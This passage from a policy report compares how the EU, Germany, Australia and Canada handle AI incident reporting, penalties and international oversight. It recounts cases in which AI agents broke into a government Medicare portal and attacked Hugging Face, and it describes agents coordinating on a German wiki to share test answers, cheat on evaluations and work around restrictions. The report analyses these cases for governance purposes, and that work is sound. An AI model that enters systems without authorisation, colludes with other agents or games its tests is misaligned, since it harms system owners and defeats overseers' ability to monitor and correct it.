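| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In every case the deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, not from when the incident happens. A reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough, so Kwon's explanation that OpenAI wanted more facts first would be a poor excuse under the Code. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report no later than 60 days after that.

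The limits of two and 15 days come from the Code, although *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) attributes them to Article 55 itself. For a company such as Meta, which has not signed the Code, the only legal limit is "undue delay", and no court has yet said how long that is.

OpenAI's reporting shows how much room the definition leaves for interpretation. The company told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but sent no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May and looked for a way to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this.

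Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported a third case. From 11 May to 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for programmers, as a message board. They shared answers to their test tasks and tried ways around their restrictions. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report. Nolan and Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* connected that report with the wiki, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. Regnier did not name the incident in the words quoted, so he may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

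Specialists disagree about what OpenAI had to report. Hennis (2026), whose firm sells training on the Act, places the wiki case below the Act's threshold in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, he argues that the company may have done more than the law required. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

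### The same breach under each set of rules

Suppose the agent had broken into a similar portal belonging to each of the other governments, and OpenAI had found out on the same date, 11 August. For Australia, the comparison uses the planned law.

| | Would the breach count? | Who would receive the report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Unclear | AI Office | 16 August under the Code, if it counts |
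| Germany | Unclear, for the same reasons | AI Office and perhaps a German authority | Same |
| Australia (planned) | Probably | The government; no office named yet | "Rapidly" |
| Canada | No duty to report | Nobody | None |

In the EU, the breach would probably not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. It injured nobody, the portal kept working, and one small test file is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. If it had, the developer might have had to report an infringement of fundamental rights.

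The Code's category of serious cyber-security breaches fits better, and OpenAI has signed the Code. An agent that ignores refusals and writes to a government server has arguably committed such a breach, though a developer could quote Marles, who called the impact minor. A signatory that failed to report a breach would break its promise under the Code. But the Act's own list of four harms does not mention cyber-security breaches, so the Commission might struggle to fine the signatory under the Act unless one of those harms had also occurred.

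The EU duties might also not apply, because the model was unreleased. Even if they did, the portal's owner might never hear of the breach, because Article 55 does not require developers to tell victims.

Germany would depend on the AI Office for information. A German federal agency must report security incidents to the cyber-security office (BSI), but only once it notices them. If the agency didn't notice the breach in its system, the BSI would learn of it only if OpenAI or the AI Office chose to pass the report on.

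Australia's planned reporting duty is the broadest because it would cover misaligned behaviour even if nobody was harmed. It would probably also apply to unreleased models. The announcement does not specify which office would receive reports. The new regulator would want to know why the agent misbehaved, while the Australian Signals Directorate and Services Australia would first want to fix the vulnerability. One report could be enough for all three if the law required the recipient to forward it to the others immediately.

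No AI-specific rule in Canada required OpenAI to report the incident. The 2023 voluntary code sets no deadline for telling the government about a breach. The two pending bills would not change this, because the agent was not a public chatbot and apparently obtained no personal information. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to change when it reports dangerous users to the police, but those changes do not cover incidents involving its own agents.

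### Near misses and whistleblowers

Near misses have a minor place in EU rules. A developer that reports a serious incident under the Code also reports any related patterns it has noticed, which may include near misses. If nothing serious has happened, there is no report to include them in. The Australian review would treat near misses as worth reporting on their own.

Pilots in the United States have long been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, the space agency, which cannot fine them or take away their licences. Analysts can use these reports to find hazards, such as a confusing runway sign, before they cause a crash. AI companies could report to the safety institutes in a similar way, since most of the institutes have no power to punish anyone. This would work less well than in aviation because an AI company that reports a problem may lose customers to a rival that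 reported nothing, while a pilot has little to gain from hiding a confusing sign.

Sometimes only a developer's staff know about an incident. Nolan writes that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured the employees.

The EU gives the clearest legal protection to employees who report to a regulator. Its Whistleblower Directive forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of many EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act adds the Act to that list. The AI Office also has a confidential channel for such reports. However, this protection is for reporting breaches of the law, so if the wiki case was not a serious incident under the Act's narrow definition, OpenAI broke no reporting duty by staying silent, and an employee who reported it might have less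 protection.

Australia protects employees who report corporate misconduct, but none of the six planned duties creates a channel for reporting AI safety concerns. Canada's Criminal Code forbids employers to punish staff for reporting an offence to the police, but it does not protect staff who report legal conduct. All these laws are also limited in practice because most of the people who know about a frontier model's failures work in California, and regulators elsewhere can accept their information but may be unable to protect their jobs.

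### The case for broad reporting, and two worries

The order of events in 2026 is the best argument for a low reporting threshold. OpenAI's agents were on the German wiki from May and entered the Medicare portal in June, and others attacked Hugging Face in July. Nolan notes that the wiki case closely resembles the Hugging Face attack, since in both the agents used a message board to help each other cheat on their tests. A regulator that had known about the wiki could have asked OpenAI whether agents in its other tests could communicate with each other.

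Even so, broad reporting might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Activity on the wiki stopped after people linked to OpenAI visited the site, which researchers took as a sign that staff had found out and intervened. This happened only days before the attack, so a report due within 15 days could have arrived too late. OpenAI did not know about Medicare until August.

Incident reports can expose weaknesses. A description of the flaw in the Medicare portal would have helped any criminal who read it before Services Australia fixed the flaw. Cyber security minister Tony Burke said that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics. This is a good reason to keep technical details secret for a while, but a stronger reason to report quickly. Others could have found the Medicare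 flaw during the month it stayed open after OpenAI knew of it.

The AI Office could publish the date of each report and the type of incident without revealing technical details that would help hackers. Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report had reached the Commission, so the public cannot judge whether it met the deadline.

The other worry is the number of reports. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and is spending more than US$500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records for others. If it reported every incident it found separately, the AI Office would have little time for other work. Researchers attributed 14,666 edits on the German wiki to 3,103 agents, which could count as one incident or thousands.

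Two reporting tracks would keep the number of reports manageable. If an agent entered a system without permission or escaped from its test environment, the developer would report it within days, even if the damage was small. The developer could cover failed attempts and lesser misbehaviour in a monthly summary, with counts and a few examples. Regulators could then see a problem growing without opening a file on each case. This would suit Australia, which has not drafted its law yet, and the EU could add the monthly summary to the Code.

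More reports will help only if they are accurate, and a company that investigates itself decides what to examine. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in outside researchers but set the terms of their review. They had a few days on site and covered roughly the week around the breach. According to Nolan, the review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued afterwards. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. A reporting duty should therefore require the company to preserve its logs until the regulator has decided whether to investigate.

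### A shared reporting format

The September Call asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. The European Commission published a standard template in November 2025, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI announced its own reporting framework in September 2026, soon after complaining that the industry had no clear standard for misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment.

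Governments could use a shared form without agreeing on a definition of a serious incident, which could take years to negotiate. The form could record what the agent's task was, which systems it entered, what it read or changed, whether it reached personal data, and whether the danger continues. Each government could then apply its own law to these facts. The form would also have to identify the model and its safeguards, even if the model is not on sale.

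It should ask separately for the dates of the event, its discovery and each notification, all in one time zone. In the Medicare case, some accounts date the breach to 18 June and others to 19 June, because it was already the next morning in Canberra. A single reference number for related events would stop three governments from counting one group of agents as three incidents.

The form would need a short public section and a confidential one for the authorities and the victim, who could share it with others once the vulnerability was fixed. Governments would also have to agree on who may pass a report to another country, for example to give the early warnings promised in the Paris declaration. Each government would have to name an office that reads reports day and night, because even a perfect form would have gone unread in the Services Australia inbox until the following afternoon.

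## Whether voluntary commitments suffice, and whether penalties can be enforced

A shared reporting form is useful only if companies fill it in truthfully, even when doing so loses them customers. Governments disagree about whether companies will do this without a law and whether a law would make them. Of the three systems, only the EU has penalties in force for frontier developers. By early December 2026, the European Commission had sent these companies questions but had not issued any orders or fines.

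### The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules claim that competition weakens voluntary commitments, that outsiders cannot check whether companies keep them, and that penalties change what companies do.

Anthropic's record is good evidence for the claim about competition. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes sense for Anthropic, because a pause sets back the company and protects few people if a rival releases an equally dangerous model. A law that applied to every developer would remove that reason for breaking the promise, at least among companies that obeyed the law.

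By contrast, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a September Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. No regulator had ordered the delay. But the summer's break-ins had put OpenAI under unusual pressure, the Commission was already asking developers about safety, and the company could keep selling its existing models. It can also release the new one whenever it likes. The decision shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay after a public failure, but not that it will do so reliably.

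Little is known about whether companies have kept their earlier promises, which supports the claim that voluntary commitments are hard to check. Under the Seoul pledges, each company decides for itself whether it has reduced a model's risks sufficiently, so outsiders can hardly prove that a company has broken its pledge. Nobody audits compliance with Canada's 2023 code, and the British government will not say which companies let its institute test their latest models.

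A legal duty does not solve this problem by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on the July break-ins before the public heard of them, according to officials quoted by Euronext. But in November Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the Commission had learned of other cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify figures such as compute use and test results. A statute therefore also needs inspectors who can check developers'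 claims.

The best evidence on the effect of penalties comes from another field. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large online platforms. According to etailment, Google changed its search results in September so that they no longer favoured its other services. However, a developer's safety testing is much easier to hide than search results, which anyone can look at.

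Duties without penalties have worked less well. More than 30 companies still had not published a detailed training summary when the Commission's year without enforcement powers ended. If most of them publish one now that they face a fine, that would be good evidence that penalties work on AI developers too. The Commission could settle the question by publishing how many have done so.

### The case for voluntary commitments

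Supporters of voluntary commitments point to speed, expertise and access to models, and they are right about speed. A company can rewrite its safety policy in a week, whereas the European Commission had to wait more than five years after proposing the AI Act before it could fine a model developer. Canada had a voluntary code within a year of ChatGPT's release and still has no frontier law. But a company can also drop a voluntary commitment quickly. The EU has tried to combine speed with binding force by setting the duties in a statute and leaving the methods to a Code that it can revise more easily.

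Developers also know more about their models than any official does. This is a good reason to let them choose how to test for a dangerous ability, but not whether to test. Regulators can hire outside experts, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires officials, when appointing one, to consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Firms that can test frontier models often work for the companies that build them, so a strict reading of this rule would exclude some of the best candidates.

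One argument for voluntary commitments is that companies give more access to officials they trust. In May 2026, before the European Commission had its enforcement powers, OpenAI offered it access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO. Voluntary cooperation had therefore produced an offer from one of the two companies, and the Commission could not compel the other to give access.

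The European Commission can now demand more access to a model than its developer would be likely to offer. The procedural rules mention the model's parameters, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off its logging so that it cannot see what they test. These powers may not cover a model that a company keeps out of Europe, in which case regulators would still need the company's voluntary cooperation.

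The two approaches are less opposed in practice than in argument. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal talks with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when talks are not enough. Developers in these talks know that the Commission may use those powers if they refuse, whereas Canadian officials could not make the same threat.

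### From an information request to a fine

Suppose officials suspect that a model on sale in Europe can shut down hospital computers, although the developer's Model Report calls the risk low.

Enforcement would normally begin with a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The developer must answer, and its lawyers may write the reply, but the company remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

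If the answers leave doubts, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to conduct its own evaluation of the model. In this case, the office would probably ask for a version of the model without the usual refusals and test it on a copy of a hospital network.

The next step is an order, which the Act calls a request for measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, officials can require the developer to reduce the risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". They can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The text does not mention an evaluation here, so read literally, it lets officials withdraw a model they have not evaluated, even though they could not require the developer to reduce its risk. A court would probably want strong evidence before it accepted a withdrawal without an evaluation.

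The developer can avoid an order by offering its own remedy, such as limiting the model to vetted security firms. The Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it proves that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. New investigative steps restart that period, normally up to a total of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

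The Commission does not have to take these steps in order, and can fine a company without first ordering it to do anything. In an emergency, it can also block a model before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. This last power is in the procedural rules, but the Act's articles on orders and fines do not mention it. If the Commission blocked a launch, the developer might well ask the Court whether the Commission could give itself that power.

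### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August and Mätzler as 24 August. The earlier date is more plausible, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on them on 26 August.

One set of questions went to the companies without a detailed training summary and covered transparency and copyright. Another went to developers of advanced models and covered security, the use of outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Virkkunen described outside testing as an obligation under the AI Act, although the requirement is in the Code. If the Commission adopts her reading, companies that have not signed the Code will have less freedom to propose an alternative to outside testing.

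In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 6 November it followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor, Uuk writes. The companies replied on 24 November, and no sanction has followed, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

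Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or, failing that, in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The Commission would face two legal obstacles. The first is that the Act exempts some research, and lawyers dispute how far the exemption reaches, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could avoid the exemption by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The second is that the known break-ins happened before 2 August 2026, when the power to fine began, so the companies can argue that no penalty applied at the time. That defence would not help a company that sent the Commission a misleading answer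 in November.

Staff shortages could slow any case. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission announced 38 extra staff three days later, but it is unclear whether any of them joined that unit. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus has meanwhile expanded the office's work to include supervising products that developers build on their own models.

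Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, so four months without a fine under the AI Act is not a sign of weakness. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants the powers used early, said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By her measure, the Commission has until early February 2027, when the six months end, to do more than ask questions.

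### The size of a penalty, and what it is for

The maximum fine for a model developer in the EU is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the official text applies the 3% maximum to those violations too.

A firm with a turnover of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $600 million. Suppose that finishing its safety tests would delay a launch by a month and cost the firm $150 million in profit. If it cared only about money, it would skip the tests unless it thought that doing so carried at least a 25% chance of the maximum fine (150 ÷ 600). Because the AI Office is small, the firm might well guess that the chance is lower. If the delay would cost more than $600 million, no fine under the cap would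 be large enough, and the Commission would have to rely on its power to take the model off the market.

The cap favours fast-growing companies because it is based on the previous year's turnover. If the firm had doubled its turnover to $20 billion this year, its maximum fine would still be $300 million. Small companies can be fined a larger share of their turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

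| Law | Conduct it punishes | Maximum | For a $20 billion firm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breaching the duties for models, withholding information or access, ignoring an order | 3% or €15 million | $600 million | In force |
| Australia's six duties | Breaching the duties | "Significant" | Unknown | No bill yet |
| Australia's "failure to prevent" offence | Not taking reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm | Not set | Unknown | Under consideration |
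| Canada's privacy and online harm bills | Mishandling personal data or breaching online safety rules | C$10 million or 3% | $600 million | Before parliament |

The EU and Canadian penalties are the same in percentage terms, but they apply to different conduct. A developer that released a model in both places without testing its hacking ability could owe $600 million in the EU and nothing in Canada.

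Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence would work differently from a fine for breaching a duty. The review that suggested it also recommended criminal punishment for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", according to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026). The government has accepted both recommendations, but so far it has committed only to considering them.

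Australia has had an offence of this type for foreign bribery since 2024. If someone acting for a company bribes a foreign official, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. If parliament copied that design, a developer whose agent broke into a Sydney hospital would have to prove that its test environment was adequate. Prosecutors would not have to prove that it was inadequate, which would be much harder because most of the evidence would be in California. But the offence would be harsh on a careful company that faced a kind of failure nobody had seen before. Parliament could reduce that unfairness by making compliance with the regulator's published standards a defence.

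### Leverage over American companies

A regulator's power over a foreign company depends mainly on how much the company wants to keep selling in that market. Suppose the $20 billion firm earns 20% of its turnover in the EU and 1.5% in Australia, which has roughly one-sixteenth as many people. The maximum EU fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $600 million. That is 15% of the firm's annual EU sales of $4 billion, so it would probably pay the fine and stay in the market. If Australia set the same cap, the maximum fine would equal two years of the firm's Australian sales, and the firm might prefer to leave.

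A company can partly leave a market by withholding its newest model while still selling older ones. Local businesses then have worse tools than their competitors abroad, and the regulator may lose its right to inspect the model that worries it most. Security agencies have a further reason for caution, because they want to use the same models to find flaws in their own systems. The Decoder reported that in May the EU depended on companies for access to their most advanced models. Such dependence makes it harder for officials to fine a company whose help they may soon need.

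The US government also defends its companies. After the Commission announced the Google fine in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Such threats can work, as when Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU went ahead with the Google fine despite the risk of retaliation, but a case against OpenAI and Anthropic would be harder to defend politically, since Trump treats American dominance in AI as a national goal.

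In June 2026 Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security. About a week later, the leaders of the G7, which includes Germany and Canada, met in Evian, France. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use such models for cyber defence, iTnews reported. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued there that European access to the best models was also in America's interest.

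The restriction means the Commission cannot usefully threaten to keep a model out of the EU if the US government already does so. A fine based on worldwide turnover would still hurt the developer, but the US government could respond by leaving the EU off the list of trusted partners. The episode also shows that the US government can act quickly when it wants to control a frontier model.

### Could Australia enforce its rules alone?

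Australia has forced a large technology company to negotiate before, with mixed results. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news for its Australian users for about a week because of a planned law that would make platforms pay publishers. Parliament passed the law, but only after the government had agreed to amendments that Facebook wanted. A frontier developer could similarly withdraw its model from Australia, and banks or hospitals that had built products on it would probably object more strongly than news readers did.

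Courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments, so Australia cannot rely on fines alone against overseas developers. It could also make compliance with the six duties a condition for approving large data centres or for selling models to public agencies. The first condition could put pressure on OpenAI, which is involved in such a project near Sydney and cannot move its interest there. Neither condition would affect a developer with no business in Australia.

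Australia could easily overestimate how well its rules work, because most large developers already have to do similar work for the EU. If OpenAI sent the Australian regulator a copy of its European safety framework, this would show only that it could reuse existing work. Compliance with duties that go further than the EU's would be better evidence. For instance, a developer might let the Australian institute test a model that is not yet on sale anywhere, or report an escaped agent that caused no damage and that no victim had noticed. If companies did such things within the deadline, and kept doing them after the publicity about the Medicare breach had faded, Australia's rules would be working independently of the EU's.

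A disputed penalty would be a harder test of whether Australia can enforce the rule alone. The developer might pay, change its practice and launch its next model in Australia at the same time as elsewhere. If it delayed that launch instead, or if the government softened the duty under pressure from the US government, the test would show that Australia cannot. The government can prepare now by recording when each frontier model becomes available in Australia and in comparable countries. Without those dates, nobody will be able to tell later whether companies had started to withhold their models because of the law.

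## Whether oversight should be international

A regulator in a small market has little leverage over a foreign developer, and even the EU depends on information that only the companies have. Neither Australia nor Germany could have properly investigated the Medicare breach or the use of the German wiki without OpenAI's records.

Smaller countries are in an even weaker position. At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that an AI lab should pay if its agent hacked a bank there, and that her government needed an emergency switch as a condition of purchase, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. If Barbados alone set that condition, a developer could stop selling there, but it could hardly refuse forty countries that set it together.

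Other countries' ability to respond varies widely. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. The leaders agree that there is a problem, but their proposals for solving it differ greatly.

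### A nuclear agency for AI

The institution proposed in the September Call could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain capability thresholds. A News reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The IAEA gets its inspection powers from agreements with individual states. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites, measure the uranium and plutonium there, and compare the results with the state's records. If material is missing, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. An AI agency would likewise have only the powers that states gave it, and if it reported the United States or China to the Security Council, that country could veto the response.

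Verification would also be harder. Enriched uranium is difficult to make and inspectors can measure it, whereas a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. The closest equivalent to uranium is the thousands of computer chips that a developer needs for weeks to train a frontier model. Inspectors could count the chips and check the records of what ran on them. This could show that a company had trained a very large model, but not whether the model could attack a power station. To find that out, the agency would need the access that national institutes already struggle to get.

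The developer is normally the first to know that a model has crossed one of the capability thresholds. States could meet in time only if the developer had to tell a regulator and the regulator had to tell other governments. The EU imposes the first duty through the Model Report, but the AI Act does not require the AI Office to alert governments outside the EU.

### Carney's stability board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested an AI safety board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to monitor the global financial system and make recommendations. Its members include all four governments in this comparison as well as the United States and China. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but members promise to implement them in their own law and to let other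 members review their progress.

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, described a more ambitious "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release to make sure they do what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The Financial Stability Board leaves the inspection of individual banks to national supervisors. Solomon's board would therefore need its own testers and secure computers, or it would have to rely on the national institutes. It would also have to verify that the developer released the same version the board had tested.

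The board could not compel a developer to do anything. A national regulator would have to turn the board's recommendations into orders, as banking supervisors do in finance, and Canada has no regulator that could do this for a frontier model.

The advantage of such a board is speed, since governments could create it without a treaty. Solomon discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, but no government had launched the board by then. The G7 includes the United States but neither China nor Australia. The G20 includes all three, and a few days earlier Solomon had also convened its ministers to discuss safety.

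### Albanese's pact between the United States and China

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called for the United States and China to agree on a pact like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with rules to ensure that humans "remain in control", Information Age reported. If both governments ratified such a pact and wrote it into their laws, it could have more force than either of the other proposals, because most of the leading developers are in these two countries.

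The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward comparison, however, because it allows five states to keep nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections. An AI treaty that copied it closely would let the United States and China keep their frontier models and forbid Australia to build one. Albanese seems to want something closer to the Cold War arms control agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals and checked on each other.

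Each side would have to verify that the other was not secretly training a model beyond the agreed limits. Satellite images can reveal large data centres but not what the chips inside are computing. The two governments would need inspectors on site or monitoring devices on the chips, and both would worry about espionage. Either government could also leave the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon three years after announcing its withdrawal.

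President Trump has shown little interest in limits on AI. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said shortly before Albanese made his proposal. But Berliner Zeitung reports that the United States and China are setting up a hotline on AI. A hotline is much easier to agree on than a pact because neither side has to verify anything or give anything up.

### The framework from Bridgetown

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more modest proposal at the summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked states to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked them to develop it within a year. The framework would include independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

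The framework is meant to help countries build their own safety institutions. It could not compel developers or governments to do anything, because Gill said it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. It also needs money. Guterres has proposed a fund to help countries build AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the summit's closing statement names no donors. He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the one-year target.

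### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November, two weeks before the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments and AI companies for a joint declaration, the Paris Call. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Unlike the September Call, the Paris Call has companies among its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit reported on the launch.

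The signatories promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would include shared technical standards and testing tools, and would focus on cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control.

They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could include test protocols and results. This would help a small institute that cannot afford to design its own tests. But the most alarming findings will usually be sensitive, so the repository could make models look safer than they are. Developers could also train their models to do well on any test it contains.

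The wording on early warning is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones, and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

Developers' firmest promise is to have mechanisms that can stop a model's operations "within their control, including during training and internal use". This covers the period before release, when it is unclear whether the AI Act applies, but not copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. It also would not have stopped the Medicare breach, because OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time.

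Two of the governments' promises are more demanding for Canada than for the EU. Signatories promise to ensure compliance with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise, and Canada has no such authority for frontier models. They also promise whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation. The EU already offers both to people who report breaches of the AI Act, but Canada would probably have to change its law.

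The declaration has no timetable or penalties. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA said that it lacked teeth. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the version on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada omits the word. This may only be a late edit, but verification is also the hardest part of the proposals for a UN agency and a treaty.

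### Who has joined

The first Canadian list named Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list a day later added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Macron said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government had signed by 23 November, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The report does not name the new signatories, so it is unclear whether Australia, Germany or the European Commission is among them.

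None of the three appears to have given a public reason for being absent from the first lists. The simplest explanation may be that their leaders were not at the meeting. ABC Color, citing the French presidency, lists eight countries besides France whose leaders took part, and these nine countries are the same nine on the Dutch list. A dispute with France is unlikely to explain Germany's absence, because the two countries had agreed in July to work more closely on AI safety.

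| | September Call | First lists of the Paris Call | Founding member of the institutes' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Signed by the Commission's president | No | Yes |
| Germany | Signed | No | No |
| Australia | Signed | No | Yes |
| Canada | Signed | Yes | Yes |

Macron also argued that accepting the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of market access. France could not easily impose that condition alone, because the AI Act sets common rules for the EU market. The EU's duties are also stricter than most of the Paris Call's principles, so the condition would change more in countries without such duties, like Canada.

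### The working ties between institutes

The network in the table is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany did not yet have an institute, and China was not a member.

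Members of the network develop testing methods together and compare their results, as they did in the joint tests of AI agents that included Australia's institute. This can show, for example, whether two institutes get different results because they set up the same test differently. Membership does not give an institute the right to test a company's model or to see another member's confidential findings. The Paris Call gives the network the task of making methods and results easier to compare, but no new powers.

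The agreements between individual countries are similarly light. Canada and Germany have a Digital Alliance, under which they could cooperate on areas including AI safety, frontier AI and making their policies compatible. They agreed to name contacts who would draw up a work plan, according to AI Governance Tracker. The alliance led to their declaration of intent on AI and the Sovereign Technology Alliance.

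Under an agreement between Germany and France, their safety institutes are to cooperate with the countries' ministries, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. Canada and the United Kingdom announced their "intent to advance collaboration" between institutes in the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. Australia and Canada signed a memorandum of understanding in March 2026.

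These ties are useful because trained testers are scarce, and partner institutes can divide up the work. But if a developer refuses to let the Canadian institute test a model, a partner institute that has also had no access to it will not be able to help.

### Three objections

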